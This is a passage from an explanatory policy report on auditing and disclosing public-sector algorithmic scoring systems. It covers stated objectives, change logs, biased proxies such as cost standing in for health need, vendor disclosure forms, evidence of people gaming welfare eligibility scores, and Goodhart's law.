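Even full compliance wouldn't always reveal the objective. The lung score's 25% weight on urgency reflects a judgment about what matters, but CNAF's model learned its weights from past audits. Receiving a top-up for low earners raises a household's score because overpayments were more common among such households, not because anyone at CNAF decided that low earners deserve more suspicion. CNAF set the aim when it chose the outcome the model would predict. That outcome has a minimum of €600, so claim X's €500 overpayment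 wouldn't count. A disclosure rule for learned models should therefore cover the predicted outcome and how the agency uses the prediction, as well as the weights.

### Keeping the statement up to date

A statement of purpose written at launch goes out of date. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document to deal with this. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Designers choose the reward, but the system can find ways of earning it that they did not foresee, so a description written at launch may be a poor guide to the system's behaviour a year later.

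A Reward Report sets out what the designers want the system to optimise, why they chose that over the alternatives, whom the system affects, how they built it and how they will judge it. It also says when they will review these choices, and it includes a change log. Each time the designers alter the reward or learn something unexpected, they add an entry comparing what they expected with what happened. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller. These show that people can fill in the form, but not that it improves a public agency's decisions.

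The idea also suits systems that don't use reinforcement learning. In a public comment on HRSA's website, Neeraj Sinha describes three changes to how the lung score treats blood type. The 2023 score dropped the priority for candidates with exactly the donor's blood type, and transplants for people with type O fell unexpectedly. A correction that September raised type O candidates' points to 5, and the reweighting in November 2025 cut them to 4.7222. Sinha says nobody has published an analysis of the three changes together. In a running report, whoever proposed the third change would have had to write it directly below the reason for the second.

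For the housing agency, one entry might read: "Version 2 ranks households by how much money we expect to recover instead of by likelihood. We expect to recover twice as much per check and to check more households that owe nothing. We will review this in six months." An auditor could then compare the forecast with the log.

### Does the system pursue its stated objective?

All of this helps only if the published objective is the real one. A dishonest agency could publish "correct payments" as its objective but tune its model to save money. Perhaps more commonly, a developer takes a reasonable shortcut and nobody updates the published objective.

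The simplest test is whether the ranking responds to each part of the stated objective. Expected money is the likelihood of an overpayment multiplied by its size, so doubling either should move a claim up the ranking by the same amount. If the agency says it ranks by expected money but doubling the size makes no difference, it is ranking by likelihood. An auditor can check for this in the decision log with the method Stewart and colleagues used on lungs, if she has her own estimates of likelihood and size. Random checks can supply those estimates, but the checks need to cover underpayments too if the agency claims to care about them.

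She can also feed the system invented cases. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs, and they treat an audit as a statistical test of a starting presumption. Suppose she presumes that the agency follows its stated objective, with up to 5% of pairs in the wrong order because its estimates are imperfect. She tries 20 pairs like X and Y and finds three in the wrong order. With a 5% error rate, chance would produce three or more about 8% of the time, so she can't reject the agency's claim at the usual 5% significance level. If she tries 200 pairs and finds 30 in the wrong order, she can reject it, because chance is very unlikely to produce that many.

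Three out of 20 doesn't prove that the agency is telling the truth, either. If the law presumed a mismatch until the agency showed otherwise, the same result would count against it. Cen and Alur point out that choosing the presumption means choosing who bears the burden of proof. The agency can easily run thousands of test cases and an outside auditor often can't, which is a good reason to put the burden on the agency.

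A match between rankings can still mislead. The housing agency may check large families first because it considers their errors more important, or because each check corrects more money. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) offers a way to separate these explanations. It estimates how much each type of household benefits from a programme, then works out how much extra weight the policy must give some households to explain the order in which it served them. Its example is PROGRESA, a Mexican programme of cash payments to poor families. The method needs good evidence of the programme's effects, which many agencies don't have.

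An honest agency can also pursue its stated objective badly. Federal rules require the organ network to rank candidates from most to least urgent. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study by Lyden and colleagues that compared the current heart rules, which use six levels of urgency, with a new risk score on lists for 45,530 donor hearts. The candidate at the top of the list had an 11.2% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant under the current rules, and a 15.7% risk under the new score, so the current rules often put somebody other than the sickest patient first. Part of the reason may be how the rules measure urgency, which even a precise statement of the aim would not have revealed.

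The auditor also has to check whether staff follow the ranking. When organs go to candidates out of sequence, the computer may have applied the published weights correctly while the people placing organs followed other priorities. Similarly, a caseworker in the housing agency might skip claims like Z because underpayments take longer to fix. The auditor could detect this by comparing the ranked list with the checks that staff carried out.

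None of these tests can show what anyone intended, a limit Cen and Alur acknowledge for tests that use only inputs and outputs. If the housing model turns out to rank by likelihood, the auditor can prove that the published objective is wrong, but she will need the minutes, emails and contract to find out whether somebody chose likelihood or it was the default in the vendor's software.

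## Documenting the measures that stand in for the goal

The housing agency could rank households exactly as it promised and still check the wrong ones, because it uses the overpayments that past reviewers recorded as a proxy for incorrect payments. If reviewers checked some households more closely than others, the model may score those households as riskier.

Supporters of documentation want agencies to write down each proxy and its weaknesses, but a sceptic would reply that this only produces a list. "We use recorded overpayments to measure incorrect payments" is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it for which households the records are wrong, or by how much. How useful the documentation is depends largely on whether anybody has compared the proxy with another measure of the same goal.

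### Three layers of proxies

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) distinguishes three layers of proxies, using the example of a hypothetical model that helps a parole board decide whom to release.

The bottom layer is the data. The model is supposed to use a prisoner's previous arrests, employment and behaviour in prison, but it receives only database entries that stand in for them. A clerk may have mistyped the number of arrests. The government's employment database may omit informal work. "Good behaviour" may be recorded as a count of broken rules or as a guard's opinion.

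The model then combines these features into a prediction, which stands in for what would happen to this prisoner. The formula comes from data about other people, so the prediction can be wrong about her even if every entry in her file is correct.

The board wants to know whether a prisoner would commit a violent crime during the time she would otherwise have spent in prison, but the model predicts rearrest as a stand-in. Arrest records leave out people the police never caught, and they can't show what the prisoners the board kept in prison would have done if released.

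The designers could get closer to the board's question by predicting rearrest for violent offences only, but such arrests are rare. Suppose the police rearrest 400 of 1,000 released prisoners, 20 of them for violence. A model can learn far more from the 400 cases, but some of those arrests are for shoplifting. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a choice between more accurate predictions and more meaningful ones. An agency that publishes only its model's accuracy may therefore look better if the model predicts the less meaningful outcome.

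Developers usually test only a model's predictions, by comparing them with recorded outcomes the model hasn't seen. If the records are wrong, a prediction that repeats the mistake counts as correct. To find errors in the data, somebody has to compare the entries with other documents, as the housing family did with its rent. Checking whether the outcome is a poor stand-in for the goal requires a second measure of that goal.

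Cofone and Strandburg think agencies should generally disclose the outcome a model predicts, because a prisoner who learns that it predicts rearrest still doesn't know how to lower her score.

### Inputs that reveal a protected trait

"Proxy" can also mean an input that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode may for nationality. An agency can test for this by trying to predict nationality from the model's inputs.

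Removing the input may not be practical. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a parole model that leaves out ethnic origin but uses previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Most data have a similar problem, so designers may have to choose between keeping biased data and discarding nearly all of it.

A poor outcome measure needs a different test and a different remedy. The test is whether people with the same score have the same need or risk, whatever group they belong to. Removing every input related to race does not fix the measure, because a health model built to predict what patients will cost will still predict cost. Documentation that lists both problems under "proxies" should identify which one each entry describes.

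### When cost stood in for need

American hospitals provide the best evidence that a bad outcome measure can look like a good one. Many health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which predicted patients' healthcare costs on the assumption that people who cost more are sicker.

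The researchers could see the software's inputs, objective and scores, as well as what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get this access. The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

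Obermeyer and colleagues found that at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score would have been about equally ill.

Averages for the whole sample help explain the gap. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). The researchers attribute this to unequal access to care. A patient who can't easily see a doctor costs less, and the software treated the lower cost as a sign of better health.

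They then simulated a selection without the gap by replacing the healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how much the proxy mattered, but it isn't the result of putting a new model into use.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. By one measure, this cut the bias by more than 80%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included chronic conditions, which the researchers had counted to find the bias.

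The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed, so it may understate illness among people with poor access to doctors. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, although patients still have to turn up for the tests. Black patients had higher average blood pressure and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar.

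Documenting cost as the software's prediction target would have been accurate, but it would not have exposed the bias. Cost even seemed to be a good proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. Researchers found the problem when they compared cost with illness separately for each group. They needed to know that the software predicted cost to make that comparison, so listing such measures still has some value.

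### Why measures from one source fail together

The housing agency's records could mislead it even if every reviewer did a perfect job. Three numbers determine how often an overpayment ends up in the records:

recorded rate = true rate × chance of review × chance of detection

The chance of detection is how likely a reviewer is to notice an overpayment in a file she checks. Suppose the agency's two districts, North and South, have 10,000 households each. In an earlier year, when it had more staff, the agency checked a random 10% of households in North and 5% in South, and reviewers noticed every overpayment in the files they checked. The true overpayment rate was 5% in both districts, but the agency recorded 50 overpayments in North (0.5% of households) and 25 in South (0.25%). If the vendor's analyst treats every unchecked household as correctly paid, the model will learn that households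 in North are twice as risky, and it may send even more reviewers there.

In this example, the analyst can fix the problem by leaving out the unchecked households, since 50 out of 1,000 and 25 out of 500 are both 5%. This won't work if reviewers in South notice only half of the overpayments. South's rate per review would then be 2.5%, and nobody could tell from the findings alone whether the agency overpaid fewer households there or its reviewers missed more. To find out, the agency would need somebody else to recheck a sample of closed files.

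The calculation is harder when reviewers choose which households to check based on suspicion. The chance of review must then be the chance that they check a household the agency is overpaying, which nobody can estimate well without random checks.

Counts of AI failures have the same weakness. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) finds that countries with more capable and more digitised governments tend to have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Their systems may fail less often, or their officials may deal with failures internally before the public hears about them. The number of recorded incidents can't show which explanation is right.

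Uneven checking affects everything that reviewers record, so it makes sense to group proxies by the process that produces them. This section uses "proxy family" as a working term for such a group, though the term is not established. In the housing agency, recorded overpayments, money recovered and previous findings against a household all come from reviews. Changing the label from overpayments to money recovered would not correct the uneven checking, because the agency would still have twice as many recoveries in North. Similarly, if a parole board switches from measuring whether the police rearrest someone to measuring how often they do, its measure still depends on whom the police catch.

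Proxies from the same family can also make a model look better than it is. If the housing model uses previous findings as an input and new findings as the label, it partly predicts reviewers' current habits from their old ones. It may well do better in tests because the same reviewers produced the answers in the test data.

However, measures from the same source don't always err in the same direction. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.31 against 4.94) but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Insurance claims recorded both kinds of visit. A model that predicted emergency visits might have ranked the patients very differently from one that predicted outpatient visits. Grouping proxies by source helps an agency find shared errors, but the agency still has to check each measure.

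### What the Allegheny score predicts

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide how to respond to calls about general protective services. These calls cover problems such as truancy, unsafe living conditions, poor supervision and a parent's substance abuse. Allegations of physical or sexual abuse belong to a separate category. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county received more than 10,000 general protective services calls in 2016, and that some of the problems were due to poverty rather than abuse.

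According to Levy and colleagues, the tool's two proxies for maltreatment were another report about the child and placement in foster care. These are recorded through different processes, but they overlap because a child usually comes to officials' attention through a report. If neighbours report one family twice as often as another that treats its children the same way, officials have more occasions to place the first family's child in foster care. A county that stopped predicting reports and predicted only placements would therefore remove some of the error, but not all of it.

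Allegheny County's own web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score differently, as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The county cares about harm, but a model has to train on a recorded outcome. The page doesn't name that outcome, though it mentions a detailed methodology report from May 2019. A parent who reads only the page would think a high score means her child is in danger, when it may mean that officials are likely to take the child away.

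The tool takes its inputs from Allegheny County's data warehouse, which the county says combines more than 20 sources. A family that gets counselling through a public programme probably has more records there than one that pays for it privately. This could make the poorer family look riskier even if the tool were designed to predict the right outcome.

A local campaign page, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, lists several published critiques. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that policy hidden in the algorithm was threatening families. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights cases, said its analysis confirmed bias in the tool. The Associated Press reported that the tool might flag parents with disabilities and that the Justice Department was scrutinising it.

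The county defends the tool by saying that it supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. The county also commissioned outside evaluations, including one of the tool's effects on accuracy and disparities. A separate ethical analysis found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches.

The tool could be better than call screeners at predicting what officials will do without being better at predicting harm. The county's claim about the tool's accuracy would be more persuasive if it also held for an outcome that caseworkers and judges don't decide, such as hospital treatment for a child's injuries.

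According to the county's page, the tool is still in use and staff have helped other places explore similar models. The latest evaluation listed there is from April 2019, and the county's population, services and reporting habits may have changed a good deal since then.

### A sample entry

If the housing agency documented the family of measures that comes from its reviews, the entry might look like this:

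| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pay every household what the law entitles it to |
| Measures | Recorded overpayment (the label); money recovered; previous findings against the household (an input) |
| Source | Findings from 1,500 reviews, 1,000 in North and 500 in South |
| Who is missing | The 18,500 households that nobody reviewed; underpaid households, because reviewers recorded only overpayments |
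| Known direction of error | Makes North look riskier than South if unreviewed households count as correctly paid; overstates overpayments in both districts by including findings that households overturned on appeal |
| Alternatives tested | Random checks of 400 households in each district, with careful rechecking, found 21 overpayments in North and 19 in South |
| Next review | 1 March next year, or sooner if the benefit rules change |

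The random checks are the most valuable part of this entry. Without them, a reader would know that the records exaggerate the difference between the districts but not whether any difference exists. The checks found a rate of about 5% in both districts, but samples of this size could miss a real gap of about three percentage points by chance.

The 800 checks would also take the agency's present staff most of a year. CNAF does 6,000 random audits a year, so it can measure its errors much more precisely. A small agency could spread its random checks over several years, as long as the entry gives the dates.

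The direction of error is probably the field an agency would most like to keep vague. "The data may contain bias" is true of almost any dataset. A useful answer names a group and states whether the records make it look better or worse than it is. If the agency doesn't know, it should say so, because readers could easily take a blank field to mean that the data has no bias.

An agency can only list the errors it knows about, so a record of how it tested a measure matters more than a list of known errors. A hospital that believed cost was a good measure of need would have had no errors to list. But if its documentation had shown that it never compared cost with illness, a reader would have known to ask how closely the two matched.

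### What vendors leave out

An agency that buys its model would need the vendor's help to complete this entry. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, has a standard form for this purpose, the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover subjects including how the vendor developed the system, where the data came from, how well the system performs and whether anyone independent has evaluated it. A vendor could cover all these subjects without explaining why its outcome suits the agency's goal. The agency has to explain that itself, because the vendor may sell the same product to customers with different goals.

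In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored how much the vendors' answers disclosed on a scale from 1 to 3.

Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. But 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One described its data as "collected with proprietary methods", and another said it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten vendors gave somewhat more detail. One, for example, said its tool for reviewing permits had learned from municipalities' old project files. But these vendors rarely said which municipalities the data came from. An agency can't fill in "who is missing" without knowing whose records the vendor used.

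The FactSheets were no clearer about performance. Twenty-one reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned some kind of measure. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an agency had no easy way to compare products. One vendor answered the performance question by citing a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time needed to write reports, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

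The interviews suggest several reasons for these gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Vendors also worry that competitors will read the FactSheets or obtain them through public-records requests. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge." Some vendors build on another company's language model and don't know what data it learned from, so they can't answer fully.

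Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use FactSheets to start a conversation and shouldn't rely on them to judge quality. Vendors may well tell a customer more in private. One public official said a vendor had given an honest, imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it.

The study covers voluntary forms from one American coalition, and its examples include chatbots and permit tools, where a mistake usually does less harm than in child protection. Vendors might disclose more if a contract required it, or less if the product were controversial. Either way, the coalition's own reviews mainly check that a form is complete, and a form that gives "proprietary methods" as an answer counts as complete.

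An agency can make up for some of this by testing the product on its own cases before it buys. Without the vendor's training data, the housing agency could still run the model on the 800 households it checked at random and see, for each district, whether high scores go to households it overpaid. But with only 40 overpayments among those households, it could detect a useless model more easily than a slightly unfair one, so it would still have good reason to demand a better answer from the vendor.

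## Whether disclosure invites gaming

If the housing agency publishes its model's inputs and proxies, households that want to hide income can read them too. Agencies use this argument most often to defend secrecy. Supporters of disclosure reply that people can do little to exploit most of a published rule, and that an agency with an embarrassing model has good reason to exaggerate the danger.

Disclosure invites gaming in some systems but not in others. Evidence from welfare programmes suggests that the amount of gaming depends heavily on who can alter the recorded answers and how difficult or risky it is for them to do so.

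### When people can game a rule

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) defines gaming as behaviour that makes people look more eligible for a good decision than they are. The family that proved its rent was €650, not €900, would lower its risk score without gaming the model, because it corrected a mistake. A jobseeker who takes a course because an employer's software screens for that skill isn't gaming either, because she becomes better qualified. An agency that treats every response to a published rule as gaming will overstate the harm of publishing it.

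Publishing information makes gaming much worse only if four conditions all hold. The proxy must be loose enough for people to score well without deserving to. The information must concern something they can change. They must gain more from changing it than they lose, a condition Talbert's test left out. The change must also improve their score without improving whatever the agency cares about.

Suppose the housing model raises a household's score for leaving the phone number blank on the claim form, because such households had more overpayments in the past. Anyone who learns this can easily write down a number, and the agency will still pay them the wrong amount. This input meets all four conditions, while the number of children meets almost none. Declared income meets some, because a claimant can write down a lower figure, but the employer's return may expose the lie.

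Accurate proxies are usually hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for applicants who once volunteered for ten hours, plenty of uncommitted people will qualify, and more will do so once they know the rule. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, an applicant has to volunteer for 2,600 hours, and few people would do that just to get the job.

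Some accurate proxies can still be gamed. If only members of a gang use a certain building, entering it is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere. The gang can break the link because it is accidental. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume that an accurate proxy is safe to publish unless the agency explains why the proxy's link to what it indicates is fragile.

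### Colombia's poverty score

The best-known case of a leaked or published formula being gamed comes from Colombia. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households door to door and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, families needed a score of 47 or less to get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people.

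Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onwards, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over the following years. There was no similar gap in earlier years.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores, so whoever was cheating had mostly changed the answers and let the computer calculate a false score. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half of respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but all scored 31 and gave identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions.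 The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker appeared on all the records.

This looks much more like the work of officials than of families. Mayors have a motive, because they can expect votes from some of the people they get health insurance for. The drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. The drop was somewhat smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, although Camacho and Conover consider that evidence only suggestive.

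They also tested innocent explanations, such as Colombia's 1999 recession, which might have made more families poor. When they calculated the same score from household surveys that didn't affect anyone's benefits, they found no drop at 47 in 1993, 1997 or 2003. A recession would also be unlikely to push people to exactly one side of an administrative line.

By one rough estimate, officials or others changed the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Some of those people may well have needed the insurance, so the figure doesn't measure how much money went to the wrong families.

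The Colombian case is weaker evidence for secrecy than it first appears. The government gave the formula to officials who entered the data and stood to gain votes, so keeping it from the public wouldn't have stopped them. Some of them had used the system for political ends even before they had the formula. At that time, many people believed that an interview alone was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews around elections. The government kept the formula secret when it introduced a new questionnaire and score in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating that version too.

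### What households do

Every few years, Indonesian officials ask poorer households about their possessions, and the government decides who gets benefits using a formula it keeps secret from them. For the 2015 round, which covered 25 million households, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to vary the questionnaire at random between the 34 provinces (*The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, 2020). In some provinces officials asked about flat-screen televisions, and in others about the number of rooms. Separately, they asked about active SIM cards in some provinces and modern toilets in others.

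Six months later, a national survey unrelated to benefits asked some 300,000 households what they owned. In provinces where the benefits questionnaire had mentioned televisions, households were 16% less likely to report having one. But retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 94% of the drop came from underreporting. A year later, the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported, and phone companies' records showed no fall in the number of SIM cards.

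Households therefore hid their televisions but were unwilling to go without them. They had no way of knowing that the final formula ignored televisions.

The experiment can't show how many households lied on the benefits questionnaire itself. Only some provinces had the television question, so there was nothing to compare their answers with. Households may have lied more often there than in the later survey, because the answers seemed to matter more.

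Households in Georgia had a more precise target, because payments to poor families fall especially sharply at a score of 65,000. The government bases each family's score on its income, possessions and circumstances. In *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found nothing unusual around that line in families' initial scores, but after reassessments, more families than expected had scores just below it.

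Households can ask for a reassessment after a year. The share that did so jumped from about 10% just below the line to about 30% just above it, while reassessments that the agency started showed no jump. Households that had asked for the second visit were much less likely than others to still report livestock and other rural possessions. Their reported land and buildings, which are harder to hide, didn't change in this way.

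McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that manipulation cost at least 25% of the original spending on the families they studied, who were near the eligibility line. But they treat a request for reassessment as a sign of manipulation, and families just above the line also have the strongest reason to appeal a genuine mistake. A family that sold its cow also really does own less. The disappearing livestock makes cheating likely, but some of that 25% may have gone to people who were entitled to it.

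In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried to design a rule that would still work after it was published. They paid participants according to how they used their smartphones, measured how hard it was to change each kind of behaviour, and built rules that took this difficulty into account. For example, it is easier to send more texts than to get other people to call. When participants knew the rules, these worked better than rules produced by ordinary machine learning. This is encouraging evidence for publishing rules, but an agency would need to find out how hard it is for people to change each input, and claimants have more at stake than participants in an experiment.

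The results are consistent with each other if people mostly make the easy changes. A Colombian official could lower thousands of scores at a keyboard. A Georgian farmer could move his animals before the inspector arrived. Indonesians could easily deny owning a television, but giving it up meant losing something useful for an uncertain reward.

None of the three welfare studies compared places that published the full formula with similar places that kept it secret, so the studies don't show how much the weights add to what people already learn from the questions. A country that uses a score like Colombia's could find out by publishing the formula in a random half of its regions and auditing both halves.

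### Using errors to decide what to publish

An agency often knows more than anyone else about how easily people could game its model, but it may prefer secrecy for other reasons. Cofone and Strandburg call this a principal-agent problem. The agency acts on behalf of the public, its principal, but their interests differ because publication can embarrass the agency or force it to spend money on a better model.

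Their solution is to look first at the model's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake and for whom. The housing model's errors might look like this, assuming that the agency overpays 500 of the 10,000 households in each district:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Households checked | 700 | 300 |
| Overpayments found | 200 | 200 |
| Households checked that owed nothing | 500 | 100 |
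| Overpayments missed | 300 | 300 |

The model finds the same number of overpayments in both districts, but a household in North that owes nothing is five times as likely to be checked as one in the other district. Publishing this table wouldn't help anyone cheat. Cofone and Strandburg would require such figures for important decisions, along with figures on how outcomes differ between groups.

Whether the risk of gaming justifies secrecy depends on the model's errors. If a model makes few mistakes for any group, gaming is rarely a good reason for secrecy, and outsiders also have less need to examine the model. If it makes many mistakes of every kind, the agency should arguably publish almost everything, because gaming could not make the model much less accurate.

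In the difficult middle cases, the agency would have to justify any large imbalance between kinds of error or between groups. An agency may reasonably prefer to err on the generous side with food aid, because refusing a hungry family does more harm than helping a family that could manage without. But if the housing agency can't explain the difference between North and South, the presumption should favour further disclosure. An agency that says it has no error figures would fail the test immediately, and policymakers could make it stop using the model.

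An agency's mistakes can also undermine its argument for secrecy. If its model already gives many people benefits they don't qualify for, and the agency has done nothing to fix this, its concern that publication would help a few more people get them is hard to take seriously.

The test works only if someone knows the right answer, and a table based on reviewers' old findings will repeat their mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg accept that agencies often have to use imperfect data, but would require them to explain how they calculated the figures.

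The categories are also less clear when a model is used to detect something rare. The housing model checks only 3% of the households that owe nothing, but 60% of the households it checks owe nothing, and it misses 60% of overpayments. Its performance can therefore look good or terrible depending on which error rate is used. It still does far better than random selection, so gaming could do real damage. An agency shouldn't have to publish every detail of a fraud model just because one of its error rates looks bad.

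Cofone and Strandburg don't treat disclosure as all or nothing. Applied to the housing agency, their approach might lead to this division:

| Information | Who should get it |
|---|---|
| Errors and outcomes for each group | Everyone |
| The outcome the model predicts; where its training data came from; its intended uses; how the agency monitors it | Everyone |
| Inputs that are costly or impossible to change, such as the number of children, and their weights | Everyone |
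| Easily changed inputs, such as a blank phone number, and exact cut-offs | Independent auditors or an expert public body; a court, under an order that keeps them confidential |
| A household's own data | That household |

They consider public disclosure the best option where it does no harm. Auditors and public bodies can have interests of their own, so if inspectors replace the public, somebody has to oversee the inspectors. Technical material may need expert readers as well as the public, because most people can't do much with partly redacted code.

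### When insiders game the system

Secrecy does not stop people who already know the rule from gaming it. McConnell and Millán-Quijano distinguish between manipulation by those who receive a benefit and manipulation by those who provide it. Besides Colombia's officials, they cite studies of teachers who changed pupils' marks in important tests and of "upcoding" in health insurance, where patients are recorded as sicker than they are to bring in more money.

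A target can create the same problem even when staff are honest. Suppose the housing ministry tells the agency to find 500 overpayments a year instead of 400. Reviewers could concentrate on €5 mistakes that take two minutes to prove, or count an error that lasted three months as three errors. The agency would meet its target without paying households any more accurately. Outsiders could notice this more easily if the agency published how it counts overpayments.

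Staff may also try hardest to avoid the mistakes they will be blamed for. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the public is likely to hear about it, but few people notice when a defendant is jailed unnecessarily. Cofone and Strandburg make a similar argument about PredPol, software that predicted where crimes would happen. They cite an analysis in which more than 99% of its predictions were wrong, and they attribute this to police departments complaining when the software misses a crime but not when it sends officers to the wrong place. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence about the departments' complaints.

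It can be very hard to tell whether professionals are gaming a rule or helping their patients. Under the US rules for donor hearts, a patient's urgency level depends partly on their treatment. When the current rules took effect in October 2018, a patient who needed a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart circulate blood, could qualify for the second-highest level. Doctors then used the pumps much more often in patients waiting for a transplant.

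Some doctors may have chosen a pump to move a patient up the list. Others may have thought it was the best treatment, or expected a short wait that made a temporary device more practical. The choice can make sense for an individual patient even if it makes the whole system worse, because each patient who moves up pushes someone else down. A measure that doctors can't change so easily, such as a blood test, would be harder to game, but it could miss something that an experienced doctor notices.

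Vendors can game the tests that agencies use to choose a product. The housing agency checked 800 households at random and found overpayments in 40. A vendor might have 50 versions of a model, each of which would find half of all overpayments in real use. In a test on these households, each version would find about 20 of the 40, but the results would vary by luck. If the versions make mistakes independently, the best would find about 27. A vendor that tries all 50 and submits only the best can advertise a success rate of 68% for a model whose real rate is 50%.

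A vendor can game a test without intending to deceive anyone, because developers routinely keep the version that tests best. The agency can protect itself by keeping the test cases secret, letting each vendor submit only one version, and running a final test on households that it checks after the vendor has handed over the model. Secrecy is appropriate here because the agency can still publish how the test works and all the results.

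### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The warning is useful, but it is a poor guide to how much damage a particular target will do, because some do much more than others.

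El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show mathematically that the damage depends on the proxy's largest errors. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. They then ask what happens to the link between M and G among the cases with the highest values of M, since those are the ones that somebody using the measure would choose.

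Suppose the housing agency ranks all 20,000 households by estimated overpayment, and no real overpayment exceeds €4,000. If every estimate is within €50 of the truth, the top 20 households will all have large overpayments. But if one household in 1,000 also has a typing mistake that adds €5,000 to the estimate, those 20 mistakes will fill the top 20 places. The mistakes do more harm when the agency is more selective. If it checks the top 1,000 households, it wastes only 20 checks, but if it checks just the top 20, it may find almost nothing.

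Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the link between measure and goal weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. In what they call a weak Goodhart's law, raising the measure eventually stops improving the goal. When the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the link can turn negative, so that raising the measure further makes things worse, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

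They also give a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most agencies would consider very good, choosing fewer than about the top half of cases may do harm. At 0.99, choosing fewer than about the top 14% may do harm. The housing agency checks the top 5%, so it would need a correlation of nearly 0.999 by the same formula.

These figures describe a simple mathematical model, and many real proxies have limits on how wrong they can be. A score that runs from 0 to 100, for example, can be off by at most 100. But the result still suggests that an agency should document the size of the worst errors as well as the average one, and remove implausible values before ranking anybody.

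The basic result doesn't require cheating, since selection alone is enough. Gaming can make matters worse because the people with the most to hide often have the strongest reason to distort the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the worst cases also have the heaviest-tailed errors, strict selection on the measure can in principle do unlimited harm to the goal. For example, a hospital with dangerous delays has more reason than a good one to falsify its waiting times. If the government rewards only the hospitals with the shortest reported waits, it could reward some of the worst.

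### How to detect gaming

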